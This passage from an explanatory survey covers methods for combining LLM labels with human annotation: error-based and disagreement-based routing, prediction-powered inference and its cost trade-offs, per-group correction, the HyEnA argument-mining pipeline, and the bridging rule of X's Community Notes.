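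ACT, the method that uses a second model as critic, also starts from a fixed human budget. One LLM labels everything, the critic estimates the chance that each label is wrong, and people check the labels with the highest estimates. Lin and colleagues tested ACT by training a small model on the corrected labels and comparing it with one trained entirely on human labels. For detecting irony in tweets, the small model was 70.2% accurate with human labels, 60.7% with GPT-4o's labels and 68.5% with ACT's labels, after people had checked 34% of the tweets. For detecting emotions, people checked 18%, and accuracy was within half a percentage point of that achieved with human labels alone.

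The saving of up to 90% comes from recognising car models in photographs, where GPT-4o made few errors. In each test, Lin and colleagues set the human budget equal to GPT-4o's error rate. A real project would first have to estimate that rate from human labels. The irony results varied by about three points between training runs, so the remaining gap of 1.7 points is uncertain.

HyPAC suits projects that must keep errors below a set rate and can pay for as many human labels as that takes. ACT and Wayfair's router suit projects that have a fixed budget for human labels and can tolerate whatever errors remain. ACT is easier to set up because its critic needs no training, while Wayfair's router needs thousands of labels before it can be used.

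### What an error limit allows

An error limit restricts only the average. Suppose 90% of comments are clear and the LLM gets all of them right, while 10% are divisive and its labels on them are no better than a coin toss:

0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 50% = 5%

The project meets a 5% error limit even though half the labels on divisive comments are wrong. If 2% of comments contain a regional slur that the LLM doesn't know, it can even mislabel all of them and stay within the limit, with three percentage points left for other errors. The method also counts human labels as free of error, so if people label a fifth of the items, the LLM's labels on the rest can have an error rate of 6.25% and still meet the limit.

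Better confidence scores would reduce these errors but wouldn't protect minority views, because a label that matches the majority counts as correct however many people disagree. Suppose 60% of a large population would call a comment harmless and 40% would call it offensive. In a random pool of 101 people, the majority label would be "harmless" about 98% of the time. An LLM with an exact estimate of this split should therefore be 98% confident in "harmless". The chance of error is 2%, so the cost rule with a 5% threshold would leave the comment to the LLM, and nobody would record that 40% of people would call it offensive.

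Routing by error catches some divisive items, because LLMs make more mistakes on them. In the experiments by Nakamura and colleagues, on the tasks with higher human agreement, LLMs agreed with a given human coder on 89% of texts when the two other coders agreed with each other, but on only 66% when those two disagreed. A router that predicted when LLMs would disagree with individual coders would therefore send people a disproportionate number of divisive texts. It would still miss the divisive texts on which the LLM reliably gives the majority's answer, and these will become more common as LLMs improve.

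One remedy is to set a separate error limit for each kind of item that matters, such as comments about a particular religion. Each kind then needs its own calibration sample, and 400 labels per kind soon become expensive. Another remedy is to change the definition of error. HyPAC's guarantee works with other measures of loss, so a project could ask the LLM to estimate the share of people who would object and use the difference between the estimate and the real share as the loss. That would require several human labels instead of one for each calibration item, and several for each item the router sends to people.

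### Routing by predicted disagreement

The alternative is to send people the items they are likely to disagree about, whether or not the LLM is likely to be wrong. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* argues that disagreement is part of what a subjective task measures and that there may be no single correct label. If so, predicted disagreement among people is a better guide to which items need human labels than the LLM's chance of error.

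The cost rule changes accordingly. Ask k people when

d × V > k × h

where d is the chance that the item is divisive and V is what a record of the split is worth to the project. With ten people at 10 cents each and a value of $4, an item is worth sending when d exceeds 25%. Asking only one person would defeat the purpose, since one label can't show a split.

Baumler, Sotnikova and Daumé developed an early version in *Which Examples Should Be Multiply Annotated?* (2023), for projects that buy labels to train a model. They first collect several labels each for a small set of items and train a predictor of how much annotators will disagree. They then buy more labels for the items where this prediction differs most from the model's uncertainty. Items on which the model is confident but people probably disagree therefore get high priority, though an error-based router would not send them to annotators.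 Their method needed at least 24% fewer labels on average than the alternatives they tested. On tasks with a lot of disagreement, choosing items only by the model's uncertainty did worse than choosing at random.

*ACTOR* (2023) extends the idea with a model that has a separate output for each annotator, and reports an advantage over single-output models. Differences among the outputs can show which items people will disagree on. Like the alt-test, this approach requires a record of who gave each label and enough labels from each person.

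A project without such data can use disagreement among LLMs. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 LLMs label each text and measured their disagreement as Gini impurity, 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of models that chose "yes". It is 0 when all the models agree and 0.5 when they split evenly. In the seven tasks with higher human agreement, Gini impurity averaged 0.075 on texts where the three human coders were unanimous and 0.250 on texts on which they disagreed. The averages for the other seven tasks were similar, at 0.085 and 0.239.

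They also tested the signal on new people, giving 165 crowdworkers the ten texts per task on which the LLMs agreed most and the ten on which they agreed least. The crowdworkers' impurity was 0.14 higher on the texts with the least LLM agreement. Disagreement among LLMs therefore helps to find texts that will divide people, although comparing the two extremes makes the signal look stronger than it would be on a typical text.

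However, it misses many divisive texts. On the texts that split the human coders, the LLMs' average impurity was only about 0.26, the level produced when two of 13 models dissent. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) warns that LLM judges tend to agree with each other more than people do, which could hide valuable disagreement on contested tasks such as detecting hate speech. If no LLM recognizes a regional slur, all 13 will label the comment harmless.

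Nakamura and colleagues want people to review the texts found this way and clarify the instructions until the disagreement is as small as possible. A project meant to record different views should instead keep the instructions unchanged and collect more labels on those texts.

A disagreement predictor helps more when its predictions correlate more strongly with actual disagreement. The table shows what share of the most divisive 10% of items a router would send to people if it could send them only 10% of all items. The figures are rough because they assume that predicted and actual disagreement are jointly normally distributed.

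| Correlation | Share of the most divisive tenth that reaches people |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 10% |
| 0.20 | 17% |
| 0.47 | 31% |
| 0.64 | 42% |

The positive values come from three predictors described earlier: repeated answers from LLMs (0.20), a small model trained on a few human labels per item (0.47) and a small model trained on 100 labels per item (0.64). Even with the best of these, a router would miss more than half of the most divisive items.

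Training on disagreement can improve an LLM's stated confidence considerably. Lu and colleagues trained their two models on between 2,000 and 6,600 items per task, each with three to six human labels. For sarcasm, training Llama 3.1 on majority labels raised its accuracy from 53% to 85%, but the shares implied by its confidence were still off by 0.31 on average, partly because it had become too confident on items that divided people. Adding written explanations and confidence scores to the training reduced this error to 0.13. The full method, which also uses reinforcement learning, reduced it only slightly more.

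After the full training, the implied shares correlated at 0.70 to 0.79 with the real ones across the three tasks, up from 0.20 to 0.66. These correlations don't belong in the table above because they also depend on how well a model predicts which label people prefer. A model can score well by separating clearly offensive tweets from clearly harmless ones, even if it can't identify the divisive tweets.

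The improvement also transferred poorly. When Lu and colleagues tested a trained Qwen3 model on a different task, the correlation rose by at most 0.02 compared with the untrained model, and in one case fell by 0.04. The average error still fell, so the models may have learned to be less confident in general without learning what divides people on the new task. A project will therefore probably need to collect new labels from several people for each new task before relying on such a router.

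Whichever signal a project uses, it should also send people a small random sample of the items the router would leave with the LLM. If 5% of those items are divisive, a sample of 200 will contain about ten of them, and having several people label each item will reveal most of those ten. Without such a sample, the project can't detect divisive items that the router wrongly leaves with the LLM, because no person labels them.

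## Correcting LLM labels with a limited number of human ones

Routing improves the labels on individual items, but many projects need only a total or an average. A platform may want to know what share of last month's comments people would find offensive, or a researcher may want to compare that share between two years. In these cases, an LLM can label every item while people label a random sample. The sample shows how far off the LLM's figure is, so the total or average can be trustworthy even though individual labels still contain errors.

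Even an LLM that passes a replacement test needs this check, because errors that hardly matter on single items add up when most are in the same direction. Suppose people would call 25% of 10,000 comments offensive and the LLM flags 30%. Treating the LLM's labels as human labels gives a 95% confidence interval of 29.1% to 30.9%. Having the LLM label more comments would narrow this interval without moving it closer to 25%.

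*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) found that statistical tests on raw LLM scores too often report differences that don't exist. For many measures of agreement on numerical scores, this risk was highest when the LLM and people agreed almost perfectly, probably because a very consistent LLM has little random error to mask a small bias.

### The corrected estimate

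Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced the method on which most of this work builds. In its simplest form, *prediction-powered inference* adds the average gap between people and the LLM on the checked items to the LLM's figure for all items:

corrected share = LLM's share on all items + (people's share on the sample − LLM's share on the sample)

Suppose the LLM flags 30% of 10,000 comments. People check 500 of them, chosen at random, and flag 26%, while the LLM flags 31% of the same 500. The corrected share is 30 + (26 − 31) = 25%. This is below the 26% that people found because, by chance, the LLM flagged a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

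The corrected estimate is unbiased however bad the LLM is. Let L be the share of all comments that the LLM flags, and H the share that people would flag if they read them all. Over many random samples, the share the LLM flags in the sample averages L and the share people flag averages H, so the corrected share averages L + (H − L) = H. If the LLM flagged every comment, the corrected share would be 100 + (26 − 100) = 26%, the same as the estimate from the human sample alone.

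This argument holds only if the human-labelled items are a random sample. A router sends people mostly difficult items, so the LLM's average error on those items is a poor estimate of its average error on the rest.

The way human labels are collected also determines what the corrected figure measures. If one randomly chosen person labels each sampled comment, the figure estimates the share of all individual judgements that are "offensive". If five people label each comment and the project keeps the majority label, it estimates the share of comments that such a panel would flag. If each comment offends 30% of people, the first figure is 30% and the second is about 16%. A project that cares about minority views should therefore use individual judgements for the correction.

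### How many labels the LLM saves

A poor LLM doesn't bias the estimate, but it makes it less precise. If people label n items and the LLM labels a much larger separate set of N, then

squared standard error = (variance of LLM labels) / N + (variance of the human–LLM difference) / n

The first term is tiny when N is large, so precision depends mostly on how much the gap between the human and LLM labels varies from item to item. Suppose the 500 checked comments divide as follows.

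| | LLM flags | LLM does not flag |
|---|---|---|
| People flag | 110 | 20 |
| People do not flag | 45 | 325 |

The difference between the human and LLM labels has a variance of 0.13, which gives a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. The human labels alone have a variance of 0.19 and a standard error of 2.0 points. If the LLM had flagged 30% of comments at random, the difference would have had a variance of 0.40 and a standard error of 2.8 points, and the project's estimate would have been more precise using only the human labels.

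A later version, PPI++, avoids most of this loss by giving the LLM a weight, λ:

corrected share = people's share on the sample + λ × (LLM's share on all items − LLM's share on the sample)

With λ = 1 this is the original estimate, and with λ = 0 it uses only the human labels. When the LLM labels far more items than people do, the best λ is the covariance between the human and LLM labels divided by the variance of the LLM labels. In the example that is 0.65, so the corrected share becomes 25.3% and the standard error falls to about 1.4 percentage points.

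*Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) derives a simple rule for planning such a study. With the best weight, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction of about ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the LLM's labels and people's. In the example, ρ² is 0.47, so the 500 labels give an *effective sample size* of about 950. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the number of people a study without an LLM would need for the same precision.

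| Correlation between LLM and human labels | Human labels saved | What 500 human labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 9% | 549 |
| 0.5 | 25% | 667 |
| 0.7 | 49% | 980 |
| 0.9 | 81% | 2,632 |

Accuracy is a poor guide to these savings because they also depend on how common each label is. Suppose an LLM correctly identifies 90% of offensive comments and 90% of harmless ones. Under Chen and colleagues' formulas for yes-or-no labels, it saves 64% of the human labels if half the comments are offensive, but only 25% if 5% are. Its accuracy is 90% in both cases, but in the second, most of the comments it flags as offensive are harmless. Annotation projects often aim to find rare cases, which are where an LLM saves the fewest human labels.

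Which correlation between metric and human scores matters also depends on the question. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (Gao, Sicilia and Shi, 2026) studies comparisons of machine translation systems, where people score translations for quality. The amount of human annotation saved there depends on whether the automatic metric and people agree about the *difference* between two systems' translations of the same text. A metric can correlate well with human scores overall, because both are lower for difficult texts, and still save little annotation in a comparison of two good systems.

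They also tested whether corrected intervals contain the true value as often as intended. They repeatedly drew 20 to 200 human scores and 800 automatic ones from existing datasets. With GEMBA, an LLM-based metric, the intervals from automatic scores alone contained the true value only about 30% of the time. After correction, this rose to close to the intended 95%, and the intervals were still narrower than those from human scores alone.

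These guarantees assume a reasonably large human sample, because the project has to estimate λ from the same few labels. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, show that for normally distributed data PPI++ beats human labels alone only if the correlation exceeds 1/√(n − 2), which is 0.04 with n = 500 human labels and 0.32 with n = 12. Gao, Sicilia and Shi found that a standard corrected test could produce too many false positives with few human labels, and they offer a permutation test as a safer but less powerful alternative.

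Arawjo's rules of thumb, based on his simulations, are that correction is worthwhile when ρ² is at least 0.4 and that an LLM with ρ² below 0.2 is too poor to use. His software reports no statistics with fewer than 15 human labels. These limits matter little for one overall average, but they become important when a project divides its human labels among several groups.

### Cost per unit of precision

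Saving labels is useful only if it saves money, so designs should be compared by their cost for the same standard error. The advertised price of a human label can be misleading. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compares LLMs and people at deciding whether "they" refers to one person or several, reports a nominal price of $40.98 per 100 examples for crowdworkers. The researchers had to discard many workers' answers but still pay for them, which raised the price to $93.33 per 100 usable examples. Carefully recruited local students had a higher nominal price, $68.75, but cost less per usable example.

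At 93 cents per usable label, the 500 human labels in the earlier example cost about $467. Reaching the same precision without the LLM would take about 950 labels and cost $887. Correction therefore saves money if the LLM can label the 10,000 comments for less than $420, or about 4 cents each. Labelling a short comment with an LLM normally costs much less than that.

The cost of LLM labels is not always negligible. *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere* (2026) describes an online platform whose LLM pipeline labels about a million items a day, while its logs record billions of daily impressions. To extend the measurement to those impressions, the platform calibrates its existing, cheaper machine learning scores against the LLM's labels. The calibrated scores reproduce the LLM's judgements at lower cost, so any bias in those judgements carries over unless people also check the LLM.

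When a project can choose both numbers, it should divide the money so that an extra dollar reduces the error equally wherever it goes. With the best λ, that gives

human labels / LLM labels = √[ (1 − ρ²)/ρ² × (price of an LLM label)/(price of a human label) ]

With the ρ² of 0.47 from the example, a human price of 93 cents per label and an LLM price of a tenth of a cent, the best ratio is one human label for every 29 LLM labels. The ratio depends on the square root of the LLM price, so cutting that price to a hundredth changes the ratio only tenfold. A project with a fixed set of comments can label them all with the LLM and spend the rest of its budget on human labels.

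*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule and reports a case that deliberately used fewer reference labels than the rule recommends. With 50 expensive reference labels for 1,000 prompts, about 90% of the uncertainty came from having so few of them, so adding more would have been an efficient way to improve precision. Ranking systems that clearly differ takes less precision than measuring how far apart they are, and the 50 labels were enough to rank the systems with 94% accuracy at a fourteenth of the cost of using reference labels throughout.

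A project can also combine several LLMs of different prices. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives a method for dividing a budget among them. The method relies on cheap models when the budget is small and shifts to more expensive, more accurate ones as the budget grows.

### Choosing what people check

A random sample spends many human labels on items that the LLM almost certainly got right. A project can check doubtful items more often and still get an unbiased total, provided it knows each item's chance of selection, π. It then computes, for each item,

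LLM label + (human label − LLM label) / π if a person checked it, or just the LLM label if nobody did

and averages the results. A checked comment with a 20% chance of selection stands for five comments like it, so its correction counts five times. One with a 2% chance counts fifty times, and a single surprise can then move the whole estimate. Methods of this kind therefore keep every item's chance above some minimum.

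This approach can also combine correction with routing. If the router gives even the safest items a small, known chance of human review, the resulting human labels can correct the total as well as individual items.

According to *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025), whether mixing cheap and expensive ratings is worthwhile depends on how large the cheap rater's errors are overall, how much the expensive ratings vary, and how unevenly the cheap rater's errors are spread. If the LLM is equally unreliable on every comment, choosing comments for human labelling at random works as well as any other rule, because no comment's LLM label is more doubtful than another's.

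Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) measured how much their method reduces the number of human labels needed on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbot replies (*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*). The method starts with at least 30 randomly chosen human labels. It then learns which items have the least predictable human labels and selects those more often for human labelling. To narrow the interval to a width of 10 percentage points, it needed about 870 human labels on average, 21% fewer than the 1,100 needed by the strongest competing method.

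Their intervals also remain valid if labelling stops as soon as the result looks precise enough. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't, because someone who recalculates it after every label has many chances to stop when it happens to exclude the true value.

### Keeping the LLM's probabilities

Another way to save human labels, with no extra human work, is to keep the probability an LLM gives each category instead of only its most likely label. A comment given a 55% probability of being hateful and one given 95% would both be labelled "hateful", so the label alone loses the difference. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Xinyue Wang and Qunhua Li tested the value of keeping the probabilities. They asked GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B for the probability of each category, then ran the same correction with the full probabilities and with only the most likely label.

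The targets were comparisons, such as how much more hate speech appears on Twitter than on Reddit. With the simple correction, using the probabilities reduced the typical error in all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 3.4% to 20.8%. The reduction was 0.6% to 4.1% with a second correction, which first trains a small model on the human labels to convert the LLM's output into a better prediction.

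For that second correction, using probabilities was equivalent to saving 5.7% to 11.9% of the human judgements when separating fact from opinion in news sentences. The savings on hate speech were small. With 150 checked comments, they were 5.7% for Claude Sonnet 5, 1.5% for Qwen3-32B and about zero for GPT-5.6 Luna. Storing the probabilities is still sensible because it is free, but a project on offensive language shouldn't count on them to reduce the number of human judgements it needs.

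The hate speech results also show why the weight λ matters. The simple correction in effect fixes λ at 1. With single labels, its typical error was 5.7 to 6.3 points, compared with 5.2 for human labels alone. The trained correction lowered the error to between 4.7 and 4.9 points.

Qwen3-32B's raw labels did even better on hate speech, with an error of 3.3 points. A bias that is the same on every platform cancels out in a comparison between platforms, and raw labels avoid the sampling error that comes from correcting with a small human sample. But without human labels, nobody could have known in advance that the raw labels would do better. On the news sentences, the same model's raw labels were off by 12.3 points and its raw probabilities by 16.8, compared with 9.8 for the best corrected estimate.

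### One estimate per group

A corrected overall average can hide opposite errors for different groups. For example, an LLM might overstate how many comments older people find offensive and understate the number for younger people. Comparing groups therefore requires a separate estimate and a separate correction for each one. This is harder for small groups because a random sample contains few of their members, and those may be the groups on which the LLM is worst.

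*Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, by Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić, addresses this with *perspective-driven inference*. This method samples pairs of a text and an annotator, such as a comment and a 62-year-old woman, instead of texts alone.

1. The LLM rates every text.
2. People rate a random sample of the pairs. This first round uses half the human budget, or 100 of 200 ratings.
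3. A small model learns to predict the squared gap between the LLM's rating and the person's, using only the annotator's demographic traits.
4. The method draws the next batch of pairs, favouring annotators for whom it predicts a large gap but leaving everyone some chance. It retrains the model after each of three batches.
5. Each rating gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection, and PPI++ then corrects the LLM's average separately within each group.

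The weights stop the sampling from distorting the result. If the model predicts larger gaps for older men than for older women, step 4 will collect proportionally more ratings from the men. An unweighted average for people over 50 would then overrepresent men's views.

Mehrotra and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 ratings of how offensive online comments were, from the POPQUORN dataset. They hid the human ratings, revealed 200 of them in each trial, and compared the estimates with the average of all the ratings from each age group. The table gives the average error in percentage points for GPT-5.2, and the interval coverage averaged across the three groups.

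| Method | Interval coverage | Error, 18–34 | Error, 35–49 | Error, 50+ | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM, no examples in prompt | 11.7% | 14.05 | 18.38 | 27.90 | 20.11 |
| LLM, with examples | 53.3% | 8.01 | 10.06 | 24.54 | 14.21 |
| LLM, persona prompting | 13.3% | 13.12 | 17.50 | 28.40 | 19.68 |
| Correction, uniform sampling | 95.0% | 2.38 | 3.57 | 5.64 | 3.86 |
| Perspective-driven inference | 95.0% | 7.31 | 5.57 | 5.24 | 6.04 |

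Nearly all the improvement comes from correcting the LLM's ratings. Intervals built from those ratings alone were narrow but centred on the wrong value, so they rarely contained the group's average. Correcting with 200 uniformly sampled human ratings cut the error for people over 50 from about 28 points to 5.64. Directing more ratings to that group reduced its error only to 5.24 and raised the average error across the groups from 3.86 to 6.04.

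The evidence is stronger for the drawback than for the benefit. Each figure averages only 20 trials, and with errors of this size, chance would typically shift the difference between two methods by more than a point. The gain of 0.40 points could easily be due to chance, but the increase from 2.38 to 7.31 for people aged 18 to 34 is too large to explain that way.

Losing labels to the older group can't explain that increase either, since the youngest group's average fell only from 87.0 to 85.1 ratings, while the average for people over 50 rose from 21.6 to 25.8. A more likely cause is the unequal weights, which let a few ratings with a low chance of selection dominate an estimate. Researchers who know in advance that they want better estimates for older people could set a recruitment quota for them, sample at random within each age group, and correct each group separately. That would give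 the older group more labels without unequal weights inside any group, though Mehrotra and colleagues did not test it.

Two further experiments also reduced the error for the hardest group but raised the average error. The gains were small, but seeing them in all three experiments makes them somewhat more convincing. For ratings of email politeness, the error for people over 50 fell from 13.63 points to 11.23, while the average across age groups rose from 6.35 to 7.10. On a sarcasm dataset, the model's errors were largest for Black annotators. Their share of the budget rose from 22.9 ratings to 31.7, and the error for this group fell from 8.67 points to 8.21, while the average across ethnic groups rose from 8.59 to 9.51.

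These estimates rest on very small samples. In the politeness experiment, people over 50 supplied about 12 ratings per trial, fewer than the 15 that Arawjo treats as a minimum. The "true" average for that group comes from only about 46 ratings in the whole dataset, judging by the group's share of the uniform sample. The results therefore show that correction can recover a dataset's average from part of its labels, but not that 12 people can represent everyone over 50.

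Targeting groups can help only if the LLM's error differs between them, but often it doesn't. Mehrotra and colleagues found no reliable differences on an irony dataset or a set of tweets about Brexit, even though the Brexit tweets had separate labels from Muslim immigrants and from other annotators. They therefore recommend checking the first random sample for such differences before deciding how to allocate the remaining human labels. In their simulations, targeting helped most clearly when the smaller group made up less than 10% of the pool and the LLM's error rate was at least 20 percentage points higher for that group.

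### Comparing two groups

Sometimes the aim is to estimate the difference between two groups rather than to estimate each one well. A human label is then worth collecting if it makes the comparison more precise, which may require allocating labels differently. *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL* (Ma and Candès, 2026) presents a method for this purpose.

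OPAL starts with a score for how uncertain the model is about each item. Earlier methods made an item's chance of human review proportional to that score, which works badly when the scores are unreliable. OPAL instead learns a smooth curve linking uncertainty to the chance of review. The curve is chosen to minimise the estimated variance of the final comparison within the budget for human labels, so it accounts for the size of each group and how hard its items are to predict.

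The test closest to a judgement task used 2,300 news headlines about global warming to examine whether those containing words such as "expert" or "renowned" were more likely to agree that global warming is a serious concern. An LLM labelled each headline and stated its confidence. OPAL gave a larger effective sample size than uniform sampling or the proportional rule, even when only the proportional rule could be updated as labels came in. Ma and Candès averaged 500 trials per budget, so chance is a much less likely explanation than in the age-group results. However, when OPAL selected all the headlines for human labelling at once, they first set aside 200 labelled headlines to learn how the LLM's confidence related to its errors, and a real project would have to pay for those labels too.

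Their headline result is an effective sample size of nearly three times the number of labels collected, in a comparison of heart enlargement in patients under and over 40. Part of that gain does not depend on the model's predictions. The baseline sampled patients at random, and only 21% were under 40. By the usual formula for an odds ratio, sampling equal numbers from each age group would have raised the effective sample size to about 1.8 times the number of labels without using a model. The remaining improvement is still useful, but a project with very unequal groups should balance its sample first.

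OPAL's experiments compare groups of items, such as headlines with and without certain words, and assume each item has one correct label, whereas perspective-driven inference compares groups of annotators, who may legitimately give the same item different labels. OPAL could probably compare annotators too if each pair of text and annotator were treated as an item, but Ma and Candès did not try this. They also leave comparisons among more than two groups to future work.

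With either method, a project has to decide which groups matter before it buys most of its labels. Labels chosen to compare older and younger people may be a poor sample for comparing men and women, and if the people who object share no recorded trait, their objections are averaged into a larger group's labels. Recording more about annotators, such as their region or political views, would help in some cases. Choosing part of the human sample uniformly at random also provides a fair, if small, sample for examining groups that nobody thought of at the start.

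## Dividing the stages of a task: consultation, fact-checking notes and moderation

Routing sends some items to an LLM and others to people. A project can also divide the work by stage, so that an LLM does one step and people do the next. Finding an unexpected argument takes varied readers, but rewording a list of arguments does not. For minority views, it matters at which stage an opinion can drop out and whether a later stage can bring it back.

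### How HyEnA extracts arguments from citizens' comments

HyEnA (Hybrid Extraction of Arguments) turns thousands of comments into a short list of the arguments they contain. Van der Meer, Liscio and colleagues (2024), in *A Hybrid Intelligence Method for Argument Mining*, tested it on comments that Dutch citizens wrote in spring 2020 about relaxing COVID-19 restrictions. They used three sets of comments, each containing between 10,567 and 13,400. The sets covered letting young people meet in small groups, lifting all restrictions for people who were immune, and reopening hospitality and entertainment. The policy researchers who originally ran the consultation had one month for the whole project and analysed less than 8% of the comments.

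In the first phase, five people per set each read 51 comments. Software chooses the comments, because a random sample would mostly repeat popular arguments. It places texts with similar meanings close together in a numerical space and finds the five comments furthest from everything the person has read or written so far. It then shows the person whichever of the five a separate model rates as the clearest argument. The person decides whether the comment contains an argument and whether that argument is already on their list. They write each new argument as a standalone sentence and mark it as for or against the policy. On average, each person wrote about 15 arguments, marked about 10 comments as repeats and skipped the rest, mostly because those comments contained no clear argument.

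The second phase merges the five lists. Each set had between 66 and 91 arguments, which makes up to 4,095 pairs to compare. A new group of people judges whether the two arguments in a pair make the same point, and the majority decides. To reduce the work, the software gives each pair two similarity scores, one based on the wording and one based on topics that people assigned to the arguments. It arranges the pairs in chains in which neither score falls from one pair to the next, and asks people about the middle pair of each chain. If they judge it similar, the software marks every later pair in the chain as similar too, and if they don't, it marks every earlier pair as different. It then repeats the process with the remaining pairs. This cut the number of pairs people had to judge by about 60%. A clustering algorithm then forms the final groups, since people may match argument A with B and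 B with C but not A with C.

In the third phase, ChatGPT writes one sentence to represent each group, without human involvement. The choice of method mattered little. On an automatic measure of similarity to the original comments, none of the methods did much better than picking an argument from the group at random.

### What HyEnA finds and what it costs

The automated baseline was ArgKP, a 2020 method that selects clear comments as candidate arguments and matches the other comments to them.

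| Average over the three sets | HyEnA | ArgKP |
|---|---|---|
| Comments matched to an argument | 34% | 16% |
| Matches that people judged correct | 77% | 56% |
| Arguments listed per policy | 17 | about 30 |

In the first row, "coverage" is Van der Meer and colleagues' term for the share of comments matched to an argument, which is different from opinion coverage, the share of distinct views found. The comparison also favours HyEnA because it uses the comments that HyEnA's software had picked for being unusual, the same ones HyEnA's annotators had used to write their arguments. When each method was scored on all the comments it had processed, HyEnA was only slightly ahead on two policies. ArgKP was ahead on the immunity policy, where 83% of comments were against and many repeated the same arguments.

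HyEnA's coverage of opinions can also be compared with that of six experts, who had read roughly 3,000 comments and listed 30 arguments across the three policies. HyEnA's annotators read 765 comments, and their lists contained 25 of those 30 arguments plus 10 that the experts had missed. The 10 new arguments included one about young people's physical well-being, while the five missing from HyEnA's lists included one about herd immunity.

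The overlap also gives a rough estimate of how many arguments both searches missed. If the searches were independent, HyEnA would have found the same share of all arguments as it did of the experts' arguments (25 of 30, or 83%). Its 35 arguments would then be 83% of a total of 42, two of which neither search found. This estimate is optimistic, because rare or badly worded arguments are hard for anyone to find. If only three of the 12,814 comments on reopening make an argument, a random sample of 255 has about a 6% chance of including one of them. HyEnA's search for unusual comments should improve those odds, but it also selects for clear comments, which may disadvantage citizens who write poorly.

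HyEnA reduces the amount people have to read, but it may not reduce their total work. In the second phase, at least three people judged each of about 3,300 pairs of arguments, making at least 9,900 judgements. Producing the lists took 278 crowdworkers, compared with six experts for the manual analysis. Agreement on whether two arguments made the same point was low, at 0.34 on a chance-corrected scale. Minority views are most at risk, because an argument loses its separate place on the list if the majority considers it a version of a more common one.

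The annotators were mostly young crowdworkers from several countries, not the citizens who had written the comments. They read machine translations from Dutch, and on average reported about 5 of their 51 comments as mistranslated. They could easily have missed the point of a remark that depends on Dutch circumstances.

ArgKP is built on a language model from 2019, so these results don't show that HyEnA would beat a current LLM. Van der Meer and colleagues expect LLMs to do better than ArgKP but warn that these models may invent arguments or misrepresent marginalised groups. A more recent study, the one on key point analysis described earlier, found that the 2023 version of ChatGPT did worse on rare arguments, but the study did not include HyEnA. Today's models are much stronger and can read every comment. A useful test would give one of them the same three sets and count how many of the 40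 known arguments it finds and how many valid ones it adds.

### The scoring rule of Community Notes

In HyEnA, people find the arguments and an LLM words them. Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X (formerly Twitter), works the other way round. An LLM may write a note, but people decide whether it appears publicly. Volunteers propose short notes, usually with sources, that correct or add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. At first a note needed only a simple majority to appear, but in March 2022 the platform switched to a rule that requires agreement between people with different points of view (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026, *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation*).

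This is known as *bridging*. The version that Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, introduced predicts every rating from three numbers and a product:

predicted rating = μ + i(rater) + i(note) + f(rater) × f(note)

Ratings count as 1, 0.5 or 0. Their average level is μ, and i(rater) is how generous the rater is. The two f values are positions on a line. The algorithm works them out from the ratings alone, placing people who rate notes alike close together. In practice, the line corresponds closely to left and right in politics. The note's helpfulness score, i(note), is the support left after allowing for all this. X shows a note if its score is high enough and it passes some further checks.

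Suppose 80 left-leaning people (f = −1) and 20 right-leaning people (f = 1) rate two notes as helpful or not helpful. For simplicity, let μ be 0.5, let all raters be equally generous, and ignore the penalties that pull scores towards zero when a note has few ratings.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning raters who find it helpful | 90% | 70% |
| Right-leaning raters who find it helpful | 10% | 70% |
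| All raters who find it helpful | 74% | 70% |
| f(note) | −0.4 | 0 |
| i(note), the helpfulness score | 0 | 0.2 |

Note A has more support overall, but the raters' politics explains all of it, so the note's own score is 0. The prediction is 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.4) = 0.9 for a left-leaning rater and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.4) = 0.1 for a right-leaning one. Note B ranks higher because it appeals to both sides.

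The rule in effect lets either side block a note. A note that only their opponents like stays hidden if the 20 right-leaning raters don't support it, but so does a note that only those 20 like. Bridging therefore limits the power of a majority without making minority views visible. An accurate note can stay hidden because one side dislikes it, and Columbia Journalism Review reports that divisive misinformation sometimes goes unchecked for this reason.

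The rule also accounts for only one kind of disagreement. In *Two Fault Lines*, Andreou and Sirivianos (2026) added a second line to the basic model and refitted it to 212.9 million ratings. They interpret the new line as trust in institutions such as health agencies and the mainstream press, and found it largely independent of left and right. Two conservatives who disagree about public health agencies may sit at the same point on X's single line, so their agreement on a note about vaccines doesn't count as bridging a disagreement.

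Of the notes that had at least 100 ratings and barely divided left from right, X had published 71.5% of those that caused the least disagreement on the second line and 11.7% of those that caused the most. This doesn't prove that X wrongly hid the second group, since those notes had low helpfulness scores in both versions of the model. But in a model with one line, such a note looks merely unpopular, and there is no record of who supported it.

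Small language communities have too few raters. X published 7.76% of Greek notes, compared with 10.85% of notes worldwide. When Andreou and Sirivianos held the number of ratings per note constant, the Greek rate rose to 11.68%, and only Hindi stayed below the global rate. More Greek-speaking raters would therefore help more than a new formula.

### How AI-written notes have fared

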